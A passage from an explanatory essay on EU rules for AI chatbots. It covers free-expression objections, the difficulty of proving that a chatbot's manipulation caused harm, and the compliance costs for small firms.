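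EU lawmakers reply that limits on expression can be justified if they are narrow and proportionate. The European Union says the ban on sexual images meets this test because it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not consented. Manipulation is harder to define precisely. The European Commission also says that lawful political influence is legitimate, and that classifying a campaign chatbot as high-risk is meant to make it safer, not to suppress it. The objection is strongest against rules that would have officials judge arguments, and very weak against a ban on lying about a fund's returns or a duty to have a crisis protocol.

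Proving causation is a more practical difficulty. No saver in the earlier example could show that the chatbot had probably changed her choice. Article 5 also depends on people making a decision they would not otherwise have made. But the guidelines require a "plausible causal link", which a regulator could support with a randomised trial. The new Product Liability Directive lets courts presume causation in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Duties that apply before any harm occurs largely avoid the problem, since an inspector can check whether an operator has a crisis protocol without showing that its absence hurt anyone. However, a company can pass such a check with a protocol that does not work.

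Cost was one of the reasons for delaying the high-risk rules, and it burdens small firms most. They may also have too few customers for a useful trial. Some duties are much cheaper, such as letting savers talk to a person on request. Suppose the firm holds 100,000 conversations, and in 2% of them the saver asks for a person and talks for 15 minutes. The firm would need 500 hours of staff time, compared with about 8,300 hours to read every conversation. A lawmaker worried about cost could start with duties like this and require trials only from firms with enough customers to get useful results.
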